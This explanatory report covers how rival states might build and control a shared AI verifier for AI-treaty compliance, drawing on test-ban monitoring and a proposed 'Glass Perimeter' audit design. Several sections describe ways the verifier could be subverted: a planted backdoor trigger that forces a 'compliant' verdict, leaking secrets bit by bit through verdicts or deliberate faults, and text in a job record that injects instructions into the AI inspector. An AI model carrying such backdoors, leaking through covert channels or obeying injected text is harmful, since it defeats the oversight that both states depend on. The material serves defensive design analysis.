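# Building and Controlling an AI Verifier Shared by Rival States

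## What a shared AI verifier is and why its control matters

An AI verifier is an AI system that examines evidence and gives a verdict on whether a state is keeping an international agreement. It is shared when the states on both sides rely on it, even if they distrust each other. The agreements considered here would mostly limit AI development, though a shared verifier could also serve older kinds of arms-control treaties. No state is publicly known to have built a shared verifier or agreed to build one. There are technical proposals, mostly from 2025 and 2026, and rival states have a long history of checking each other's missiles and running laboratories together.

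A verifier is useful only if both states accept its verdicts. Whether they do depends on who built it, who holds it and who can change it.

### Why states would want one

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. The paper uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why states need it. Two states may both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does best by racing ahead while the other holds back, so neither will sign an agreement without a way to check the other's compliance. Better verification can therefore make new agreements possible. The paper's example is the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles helped bring about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

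A state can use satellites and intelligence work to detect that a rival is building data centres and power plants, even without the rival's permission. But it cannot reliably learn what the chips in those data centres are computing unless the rival cooperates. Technical papers call the state being checked the prover and the state checking it the verifier. This report calls them the inspected state and the inspecting state, and uses "verifier" only for the AI system.

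Take two states, A and B, that agree to cap large training runs. Training is the process that produces an AI model: a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers over and over until its outputs improve, and the largest runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. B has a data centre with 100,000 such chips and declares that they only serve existing models to customers. A wants to know that some of them are not training a forbidden model. (A has data centres too, and B would check them in the same way, but one direction is enough to see the problem.)

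If each of 100,000 chips writes one kilobyte of log every second, the logs come to about 8.6 terabytes a day, which would take one person some twelve million working days to read. Simple software could filter out much of this. But if B wanted to hide a training run, it would disguise the run as something else, and detecting that requires reading code and checking whether a job's stated purpose matches what the chips did. An AI system could do this for thousands of records, while human experts can do it for only a handful.

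The other reason is secrecy. The records that would clear B also contain its training methods, its customers' data and perhaps the work of its military. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some agreements. They plan for a bad case, in which armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work and a treaty has to cover that work too. B can wipe a computer or keep it locked up permanently, but it can't make a human inspector forget the training code they have read.

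### From evidence to verdict

In the example, the data centre in B writes a record of each job as it runs: the code, the number of chips, the hours, the traffic between chips, perhaps a snapshot of the model in progress. B keeps the records but at once gives A a hash commitment to each. This is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 64 characters long, which a standard formula computes from the contents. Changing a single comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file. (B mixes some random characters into each file first, since otherwise A could guess at the contents and test its guesses.)

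A draws a random sample of records only after B has committed. B loads the sampled records into an audit environment, a sealed and guarded set of computers, where the verifier reads them. The verifier judges each record compliant, non-compliant or unresolved, and people look further into the unresolved ones.

The commitment stops B from rewriting a record once A has asked for it, but it doesn't reveal whether the record was false from the start. If B's machines logged a training run as customer traffic, the fingerprint would show only that the false log hadn't changed. A verifier that reads documents therefore also needs physical checks on the machines. Harack and colleagues propose narrow-purpose verification hardware inside data centres, together with a "mutually verified data center" that runs computations on secret material without exposing it. An AI verifier would be well suited to running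 there. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

### Two opposed fears

B, the inspected state, fears theft. The verifier has to read the evidence to judge it, and a system that can read a secret can also pass it on. Even the verdicts could carry information out. A choice among three verdicts conveys at most about 1.6 bits, so verdicts on 5,000 records could convey about one kilobyte, which is too small for a large model but enough for about thirty encryption keys. A single verdict on the whole batch would limit the leak to under two bits, while a written explanation of each decision could leak far more. B will therefore want few, short verdicts in a fixed form, but A would like to know the reasons for them.

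A, as the inspecting state, fears a rigged verdict because it is hard to predict everything an AI model will do. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training, and a large model has many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can copy, study or alter the model, but cannot read off what it will do in every case. The verifier could therefore contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone adds so that a trigger they know changes the result. For example, B's engineers might train the verifier to return "compliant" whenever a log contains a certain odd sequence of job names. It would work perfectly on every other record, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to find the trigger.

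The two states also cannot settle the matter once, because chips and software change and people think of new ways to cheat. The verifier will therefore need retraining, meaning further training that alters its weights, and each retraining is another opportunity to plant something in them. A hash commitment to the weights lets A confirm that the running file is the one both sides approved, but not that the file was clean when they approved it.

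Control arrangements that reassure one state tend to alarm the other. Suppose state A is inspecting state B. A would feel safest if it built the verifier, ran it on its own machines and saw the evidence behind every verdict, but B would then be giving its secrets to A's software. B would feel safest if the verifier sat on its own soil, under its own guards, and released almost nothing, but A would then have to trust B's report of the result. B also worries, though less, that a verifier under A's influence could produce a false accusation. A mutual agreement helps a little, because any loophole A demands as inspector must also apply when B inspects A.

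### When the chance of being caught is enough

Perfect security against a hostile state is probably out of reach, and it may not be necessary. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described a covert adversary, which will break the rules only if it expects to stay hidden, because exposure would do it too much harm. It falls between the two kinds of party that cryptographers had mostly planned for, one that follows the rules while trying to learn what it can and one that will do anything at all. Aumann and Lindell had diplomatic and political dealings in mind as well as commercial ones. Their protocols may not stop every attempt to cheat, but they catch an attempt with at least some known probability.

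The condition for deterrence is short. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

If B would lose ten times as much from exposure as it would gain from a secret training run, a detection chance just above 10% is enough to deter it. This assumes that B keeps the gain even when caught. If exposure also ends the run and wipes out the gain, the required chance drops to just above 9%.

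Sampling can produce a high *p* even from a mediocre verifier. Suppose B's forbidden run leaves traces in one record out of a thousand, and the verifier flags 60% of the records with traces that it checks. A random sample of 1,000 records then catches B about 45% of the time, and a sample of 5,000 about 95%. This calculation assumes that the verifier's misses are independent of one another, and a backdoor breaks that assumption. If B knows a trigger and puts it in every record with traces, the 60% falls to zero and no sample is large enough to catch B, so whoever controls the verifier in effect controls *p*.

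A verifier can also flag honest records by mistake. If it does so for one honest record in a thousand, it will raise about five false alarms in a sample of 5,000, so A cannot treat a single "non-compliant" verdict as proof.

B also suffers the harm *C* only if other governments, including A's own allies, believe the verdict. If B can plausibly answer that A rigged the machine, exposure does B little harm. For some prizes, no realistic *C* is large enough to deter cheating. A state that thought one secret run would give it a lasting military lead might accept a 95% chance of discovery. The condition does not cover a state that is ready to break the agreement openly, because such a state is not a covert adversary. It does apply to A as well as B, so A would have to weigh the value of B's secrets against the harm of being caught stealing them through the verifier.

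### Four arrangements and four powers

Engineers from A and B could build one verifier together. The two states could instead give the job to a neutral international body, perhaps an AI inspectorate like those some proposals describe. Each could build its own verifier and have the two examine the same evidence and check each other. Or they could publish the design so that each side can build and inspect its own copy.

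Under any of these arrangements, the states must still decide who holds four powers. The first is custody of the weights. If B alone has them, it can privately test its records against the verifier and adjust them until they pass. Even a jointly built verifier is, in practice, mostly B's if its weights are kept only in B's capital. The second is approving changes, including retraining, which could be used to insert a backdoor or block a repair that would expose cheating. The third is stopping the verifier, which is a useful safeguard if it malfunctions or leaks information but could also be used to prevent it from detecting a violation. The fourth is deciding what happens when verdicts conflict, such as when A's system marks a record non-compliant and B's marks it compliant.

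### Where the diplomacy stands

The United States and China are the obvious candidates for A and B, and their governments have only begun to talk about AI. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed that Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington had produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that neither the threshold for using the channel nor the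 content of a notification was clear.

Washington also set a limit on where the talks might lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That position would most constrain any plan to put a verifier under an international body.

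Expectations for the November AI talks between the US and China were modest but concrete. A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed common definitions of serious risk, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a wider setting that would give more countries a voice. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of exchanging good practice in testing models before release, but gave no start date for the incident channel. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

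Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent reported the firmest result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it contains no military pledge. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured minimum guardrails but did not define "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and he spoke against strong regulation the same day. By 28 November neither side had explained how the military pledge would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed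 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

On 24 November, the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the formal dialogue as scheduled for that month, but there has been no public report that it took place. The leaders are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these statements mentions a shared verifier or any other means of checking. The one specific pledge would also be hard to verify. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as the hardest to verify of those they examined, with only limited prospects even after five years of work. They think states could learn to verify a cap on training in data centres in that time, but neither leader has proposed one. Researchers have gone further than the governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out three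 complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They write that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

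## Shared monitoring data with separate national analysis

Rival states could avoid most arguments over who controls a shared verifier by sharing only raw measurements, protected against tampering. Each state would then analyse the measurements with its own people and software and reach its own verdict, without having to trust the other's model or approve its retraining. Nuclear test-ban monitoring has worked this way since the 1990s and provides some evidence of what happens when rivals disagree about the same data.

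### How test-ban monitoring works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996 but is not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first and nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China, have not. As of February 2026, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, and Tonga has ratified it since. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported a UN warning that any new test could set off an arms race. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs the treaty's monitoring provisionally.

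The network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of the stations, 170 are seismic and record vibrations in the ground, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. Some of those 80 also sample for radioactive gases. CTBTO had certified 293 stations by the end of 2025.

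Technicians from the host country usually run a station, so other states need to know that nobody has edited its data. The station adds a digital signature, a short code that its equipment computes from the measurements and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the data came from that station and have not changed since. The signature does not show that the sensor's measurements were accurate. But stations in other countries record the same earthquakes, so a station whose records repeatedly conflicted with its neighbours' would stand out.

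The data travel to Vienna in near real time over satellite, mobile and ground links. In 2025 the links carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day and were available 96.6% of the time, short of a 99.5% target. The CTBTO blames most of the shortfall on power cuts and maintenance at some stations.

At the International Data Centre in Vienna, software detects sharp rises in a signal above the background noise. It combines detections from several stations into candidate events, and human analysts review these and search for others. The Reviewed Event Bulletin then lists the events' times, places and magnitudes. In 2025 the commission's technical working group approved NET-VISA, a machine-learning program, to supply the analysts' starting list. Rival states have therefore accepted machine learning in a shared monitoring system, though only to propose events for people to check.

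The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna sends both the raw data and its own results to member states, where national data centres can redo the analysis. Some states have been unable to use this material. Since 2022, a support programme has helped 17 states set up or revive a national centre.

*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) points out that the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on any event to the states. The organisation in Vienna can report when and where the ground shook, but it does not rule on whether an earthquake or a bomb caused it. Rivals could accept this system partly because it cannot find any state guilty of testing. They also had a long time to get used to it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, says that an international group of scientists spent two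 decades developing and testing the concepts behind the system.

### The false alarm of August 1997

On 16 August 1997 a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 shook the bed of the Kara Sea, roughly 100 kilometres from Russia's nuclear test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Twelve days later the Washington Times reported that US officials suspected a nuclear test. According to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, the US government officially described an event with "explosive characteristics". Russia called it an ordinary earthquake.

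*Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) sets out the evidence that Russia was right. A prototype of the international data centre, then in Virginia, located the event automatically about an hour after it happened, even though the nearest station, in northern Norway, was out of service that day. Every reasonable estimate of the location lay offshore, in water about 400 metres deep. Ringdal (1997), at the Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR, put the event at least 100 kilometres from the test site, with an estimated error of about 10 kilometres.

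The shape of the signal also suggested an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward on the rock and produces mostly compression waves, whereas an earthquake is a slip along a fault and produces strong shear waves as well. Richards and Kim compared a northern Finland station's recording of the 1997 event with its recording of a Soviet nuclear test in October 1990. The 1997 event had weaker compression waves relative to its shear waves, as is typical of earthquakes. The two kinds of wave also arrived about eight seconds further apart than in the 1990 test, which ruled out the test site as the source. A smaller tremor followed nearby about four hours later, as often happens after an earthquake.

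Seismologists in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada soon agreed that the seismic event near the Russian test site was a small earthquake, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Nilsen (1997) reported in September that a classified US Air Force study had found the same. But the US government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), and the CIA still would not say whether the event was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

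This is the best evidence that open data can correct a powerful state, but only some of the data came from the treaty's network. That network located the event at sea, while the Finnish station that helped identify it as an earthquake belonged to a separate research network run jointly by a US government agency and a group of US universities. Access to the treaty data was also not guaranteed. The Pentagon had given the prototype centre's director permission to present the data at a research meeting that September, but the director later lost it.

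### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. China called the charge "completely groundless" (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). Also on 6 February, Robert Floyd, who heads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna, said that its monitoring network had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test.

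On 17 February a second US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave a time of 09:18 GMT and a magnitude of 2.75. Floyd then issued another statement (CTBTO, 2026), reporting that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at about that time. The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometres from each other and, Osugi estimates, more than 100 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site. Both events were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a nuclear test, and Floyd said that these data alone could not establish the cause with confidence. His two statements do not contradict each other, but he issued the second only after the United States had given the exact time.

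The public US case relied on a signal recorded at a monitoring station in Kazakhstan. Yeaw said the signal matched a single explosion and did not look like a typical mining blast (Financial News, 2026). NORSAR also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region, with compression waves that were strong compared with the shear waves. That can indicate an explosion, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

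The size of the signal doesn't establish whether it came from a nuclear explosion. Osugi cites a NORSAR estimate equivalent to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. Liang summarises a 2012 US National Academies report, which says that decoupling in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If the event was a decoupled nuclear explosion, its true yield could therefore have been 60 to 600 tonnes. A test in the upper part of that range would be useful for improving weapon designs.

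The choice of method also affects how many events analysts find. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 by matching them against the waveforms of earlier events in the region. This produced 30 candidate events, where the official bulletin had one. Analysts would still have to review them, and Kitov thinks most came from mining and other industry, since 20 of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT. He does not single out an event at 09:18, so his work neither supports nor undermines the US claim.

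CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no conclusive evidence for or against a test. An on-site inspection might settle the question, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force.

### Open Skies and agreed sensors

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force since 2002, applied the same principle to photographs. Its members, which included the United States and Russia until both withdrew, could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. The aircraft carried only agreed types of sensor, which had to be jointly certified. Their ordinary cameras were limited to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. The observed state could inspect the aircraft beforehand and put its own people on board. It also received a copy of the images, and any other member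 could buy one.

The United States had better satellite pictures than Open Skies flights could provide, but it was reluctant to publish them, and many of its allies had no such satellites. Open Skies gave every member images that it could analyse itself and show to others. The observed state could not easily call them forgeries because it had copies too. The treaty's limit on resolution let each state know in advance roughly how much a rival could learn from a flight. Sharing records from AI data centres would require a similar limit on detail.

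### Which AI records could states share?

State A wants to know that none of the 100,000 AI chips in state B's data centre are training a forbidden model. Some of B's records look fairly easy to share. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) suggests a global monitoring network that would collect power-grid data, chip export data, patterns of cloud use and measurements that operators volunteer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so it may be reasonable to ask a state where its data centres are.

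B could then publish a list of its chips and the hourly power use of each building. A large training run draws power around the clock, while demand from customers tends to fall at night. If the power use never fell, A would have reason to ask why. But B might be serving customers in other time zones or doing permitted research, and if B were cheating, it could schedule its training to imitate the daily pattern.

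Even these coarse records reveal some sensitive information. Daley warns that figures on chip availability and outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is, and that a series of summary reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A can also store the records and analyse them again in five years with a better AI system. B could insist on hourly figures for a whole building rather than second-by-second figures for each rack, much as the Open Skies Treaty limited camera resolution. That would protect B's secrets better but make a hidden run harder to detect.

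To find a training run disguised as something else, A would need the job records themselves, which are far more secret than seismic waves. A seismic record can reveal that a state tested a weapon and roughly how powerful it was, but it doesn't contain the design. A job record may include a snapshot of a model's weights, which gives the recipient the model, and the accompanying code may show how to train the next one.

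Seismic waves also cross borders, so stations in Finland and Norway could record an event near Novaya Zemlya whether or not Russia cooperated. But only B's machines record B's jobs, and no neighbouring country has a second copy that could expose a false record. Each additional country that receives test-ban data can help catch mistakes at little risk to the others, whereas each additional country that received B's job records could also steal information from them.

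### What hash commitments can replace

B can give A a hash commitment to each job record instead of the record itself. The commitment provides some of the protection of a station's digital signature, because A can check whether a record revealed later has been changed. It also proves that the record existed by the date A received the commitment.

Commitments could help to show whether records are missing if B also stated, next to each fingerprint, how many chips the job used and for how long. B's 100,000 chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so the jobs and the declared idle time should add up to that figure. If B leaves out a training run that used 20,000 chips all day, 480,000 chip-hours will be missing. B could still cover the gap with a false record or by declaring the chips idle, although high power use would make the idle claim suspicious.

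Commitments cannot replace the analysis, because a fingerprint contains nothing to analyse. In 1997 independent scientists could check the US government's suspicion because they had the recordings. Kitov could analyse the 2020 data with a newer method more than five years later. A can do neither with a list of fingerprints. The agreement could require B to keep the files for ten years and open a random sample in an audit environment when A asks. That would let A re-examine the sampled files, but only while B kept cooperating. If B deleted a file, A could prove that B had broken the storage rule but not what the file had contained, and other governments would have even less evidence.

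Both sides can therefore use shared data to monitor the outside of B's data centre, but someone or something they both trust still has to read the records inside. Daley argues that the system for doing this must separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and let the inspected state check what information has left. Recent work has reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but he considers the approach unproven against a hostile state.

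### Does shared data settle arguments?

The main argument for this arrangement is that it narrows disputes to interpretation. Both seismic cases give this some support. In 1997 nobody could reasonably claim that the Finnish recording was invented, and US officials had to answer scientists who had analysed it. In 2026 the United States, NORSAR and the organisation in Vienna all agree that the ground shook at about 09:18, but they disagree about the cause. Public accounts differ on whether there was one event or two. Baker, writing before the US accusation, found no known major failure by the test-ban network.

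One can object that the state with better analysts or private information still dominates. In the dispute over an alleged Chinese nuclear test, the United States knew which minute of the monitoring data to point to. An analyst in OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) suggested that the US claim may rest on secret intelligence, and PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that outsiders cannot rule out a mistake while that intelligence stays classified. The United States is also improving its own methods. Singh's *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear explosions* (2026) reports that it set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to get better at detecting decoupled tests. States have not usually tried to remove this kind of advantage. In a database of 33 treaties,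 Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses, all in treaties between two parties, that forbid interference with national technical means (a state's own satellites and other monitoring).

The objection is strongest for small events. Many stations would record a large explosion, so a false accusation or denial would not last long. Below about 500 tonnes, the shared data may fit several explanations, and private information matters much more. Even so, private information has not settled the dispute in the United States' favor. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a German analysis, advises Berlin to take the possibility of a Chinese test seriously but still describes the seismic evidence as inconclusive.

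An AI agreement would probably produce more of these unclear cases. A disguised training run may look like ordinary business in all the power and chip data B is willing to share. A might suspect B because of a spy's report that A cannot publish. Other governments would then have to decide whom to believe without seeing the job records.

More data would reduce the uncertainty, but each government would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley points out that neither country based its number on seismology. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspections. If A and B shared only coarse data, their agreement might likewise have to leave out the training runs that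 such data cannot reveal.

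## Separately built verifiers that check each other

States A and B could each build their own verifier to examine the job records inside B's data centre, instead of agreeing on a single one. The two verifiers would work on the same records in a sealed room. If B's engineers hid a backdoor in B's verifier, A's verifier could still flag a violation. The arrangement is weak where the two verifiers have the same blind spots, because a disguised violation that gets past one will then probably get past the other.

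Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) presents a detailed design of this kind. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya assumes that B's government and companies are colluding to cheat, and that A's are colluding to steal B's secrets. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that engineers would point out its mistakes.

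### From the cable to the verdict

Cankaya would group B's chips into sealed units, perhaps a few hundred chips each, that communicate with the outside only over monitored cables. A device called a network tap copies everything on the cable and computes a hash commitment to each batch of traffic. The tap is deliberately primitive. Nobody can reprogram it, and it cannot distinguish a customer's question from a piece of a model. It sends out only hashes, and B recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure nothing else has left. The tap doesn't report the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting such taps on every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre.

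In the simpler scheme, B's own machines wrote the records. The taps close this gap because the hashes now come from the traffic itself. B can still lie in the manifest, a list B writes to describe each stretch of traffic, and the rest of the design exists to catch such lies.

When A challenges a random sample, B loads the stored traffic into an audit environment inside its own facility, so the secret data never leaves the building. The audit environment holds at least three small computer clusters, including one that A trusts, one that B trusts, and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster is a trusted computing base, the hardware and software that one party must trust for its own check to be sound.

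Each cluster receives the same input, reassembles the files, checks them against the hashes, and reruns the declared job. If B says that a certain model answered a certain question, giving that model the same question should reproduce the recorded traffic. Each cluster then screens the job for compliance, and a result leaves the room only if the clusters agree. When nothing is wrong, the result can be as short as the list of hashes that A challenged.

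The rerun has to match exactly, which is hard because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, so two runs of one model can produce different text even if nobody cheats. Cankaya would have B log whatever affects the rounding, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chip handled together. He has demonstrated exact replay on a small model, with four billion weights, using software he has not yet made efficient.

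A computer simple enough to trust is also too slow to run a large model. Cankaya proposes that it send the work to fast, untrusted chips without giving them the result B claimed. A sabotaged chip then cannot simply copy B's result, and the simple computer compares the two results itself.

The design works better for a data centre that serves customers than for one that trains models. To check permitted training, A would need to seal off a much larger area, possibly a whole cluster, or tap the far faster links between chips. In the running example, B's declaration is the easier kind to check because B says it does no training.

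### Why both sides inspect the glass and neither trusts the chips

Harack and colleagues propose that the two states verify a data centre together. Cankaya doubts that rivals could ever jointly verify a modern chip. Researchers have built sabotaged chips by changing the chemical impurities in the silicon but not the circuits or layout, and even an electron microscope would have trouble finding the change. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Chips with built-in security features do not solve this problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, notes that they require trust in the designer, the manufacturer and their handling of the encryption keys.

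An optical splitter is much simpler. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one divides between both. It has no logic in which to hide anything, and an inspector can check it under a microscope or take one away at random and cut it open. In Cankaya's design, both states therefore inspect the splitters and the other parts that only steer light, while each state trusts only the chips it made itself.

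The splitters let each side watch the other's machines. When A's cluster sends out a result, a splitter gives B an identical copy, which B compares with its own result. B then converts the signal from light to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light's colour or strength. B can also change the signal's timing. Since B could tamper with the result during this step, another splitter sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to A's cluster.

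*If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified retelling that Cankaya reviewed, calls the design Glass Perimeter because only light crosses between the two states' machines. The retelling has one hash for each model answer, whereas Cankaya's taps hash slices of traffic that may begin or end in the middle of a file. It also suggests bringing in a neutral party's computer only after a check has failed, while Cankaya's design runs all three clusters from the start.

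All of this requires guards, because A needs to know that no second cable bypasses the taps, and B needs to know that A's cluster has no radio. The audit environment might fill only three server racks, so the states could watch it far more closely than the rest of the building.

### When a check stops early

If B cannot produce the challenged data, or the data do not match the hash, B has failed the check. If the data match but the rerun gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the two states must investigate. If the clusters produce different results, no result leaves the room and the mismatch triggers an investigation. Cankaya does not say how investigators would tell an error from malice, which is part of the problem of handling conflicting verdicts.

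A could exploit the rule that disagreement blocks release. During a check, A's cluster can read B's secrets but cannot send them out, because B would see a false message. However, it can give a wrong answer on purpose to block the result, and A learns one bit when no result arrives. A's cluster could leak an encryption key this way by answering one check wrongly for each 1 in the key and one correctly for each 0.

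Cankaya's remedy is to agree on a budget, a rate of faults above which B may treat the cluster as hostile. The budget can't be zero, because honest machines will also disagree. If each of two verifiers wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about ten records in a sample of 5,000.

Ten faults can convey much more than ten bits, because A also sees which checks failed. The choice of which ten of 5,000 checks fail can convey about 101 bits, not far short of a 128-bit encryption key. Even a single fault conveys about 12 bits. That is far less than the kilobyte that free verdicts on 5,000 records could leak, but Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits from the audit environment could matter. The states could hide which check failed by releasing one result for the whole sample, but then a single honest mistake would hold up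 everything.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a fraction *v* of B's work breaks the agreement and that every check of a violation finds it. The chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is

(1 − *v*)ⁿ.

A wants to know the largest *v* that would still make a clean result plausible. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving gives *v* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This limit does not depend on the size of the data centre. After 300 clean checks, A can say with 95% confidence that violations make up less than about 1% of the work. After 10,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.03%.

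Real screening will miss some violations. If it catches a share *s* of those it examines, the limit becomes 3/(*s* × *n*). If *s* is one half, 300 clean checks show only that the violation rate is below 2%.

The sample should be drawn at random by chip-hour rather than by record, because a forbidden run could otherwise be hidden in a few enormous records. An upper limit of 1% on the forbidden share of B's 2.4 million daily chip-hours still allows 24,000 hidden chip-hours a day. If A makes 300 checks every day for a month and all are clean, the limit for the whole month is still about 24,000 chip-hours, because the sample grows in proportion to the workload. A training run on 20,000 chips for three months uses about 43 million chip-hours. A few hundred checks a day would be more than enough to rule out a run of that size, even if screening missed half of the forbidden work it checked.

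Cankaya hopes eventually to replace the audit environment with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let B prove mathematically, without showing anyone the data, that a job ran as declared. With current methods, a single chip takes about 13 minutes to produce one proof for a model of 13 billion weights. He estimates that 100 of the 200,000 chips in a data centre could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough for a limit of 0.028%. Someone would still have to judge whether the declared job was allowed.

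Sample size is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. But the calculation no longer holds if B finds a disguise that the screening always misses.

### The AI verifiers in the room

Ordinary software can do some of the screening, such as comparing hashes to check whether a model is on an approved list. Deciding whether a model's answers amount to a forbidden use takes judgement, and for this Cankaya suggests inspector agents, which are the actual AI verifiers. His design can run any program as the inspector, and he does not choose one.

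He describes two early examples. Hausenloy and Li gave a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, readings of some chips' power use, memory and temperature. It classified whether the chips were training or serving a model, and how large the model was. A system called Agentic Witnessing has a language model read private files and return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Cankaya lists resistance to deliberate deception as an open problem for such agents. For example, B could write a sentence into a job record, and the AI model could take it as an instruction to pass the job.

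A and B would each have to build their own verifier, because Cankaya treats software as untrusted unless the state relying on it made it or can prove mathematically that it works as specified, and nobody can prove this for a large AI model. The design releases nothing until both sides' checks agree. Honest clusters that rerun the same job will get the same result, but honest AI models that judge the same job often will not, and the paper does not resolve this problem.

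### Do separate verifiers make the same mistakes?

Let *q* be the chance that a verifier misses a violation, and let *r* be the correlation between the two verifiers' misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that they always coincide. If both verifiers have the same *q*, the chance that both miss is

*q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*).

With *q* at 10%, 1% of violations get past both verifiers if *r* is 0, and 5.5% do if *r* is 0.5. The difference hardly matters for violations picked at random, since the pair still catches about 95% of them.

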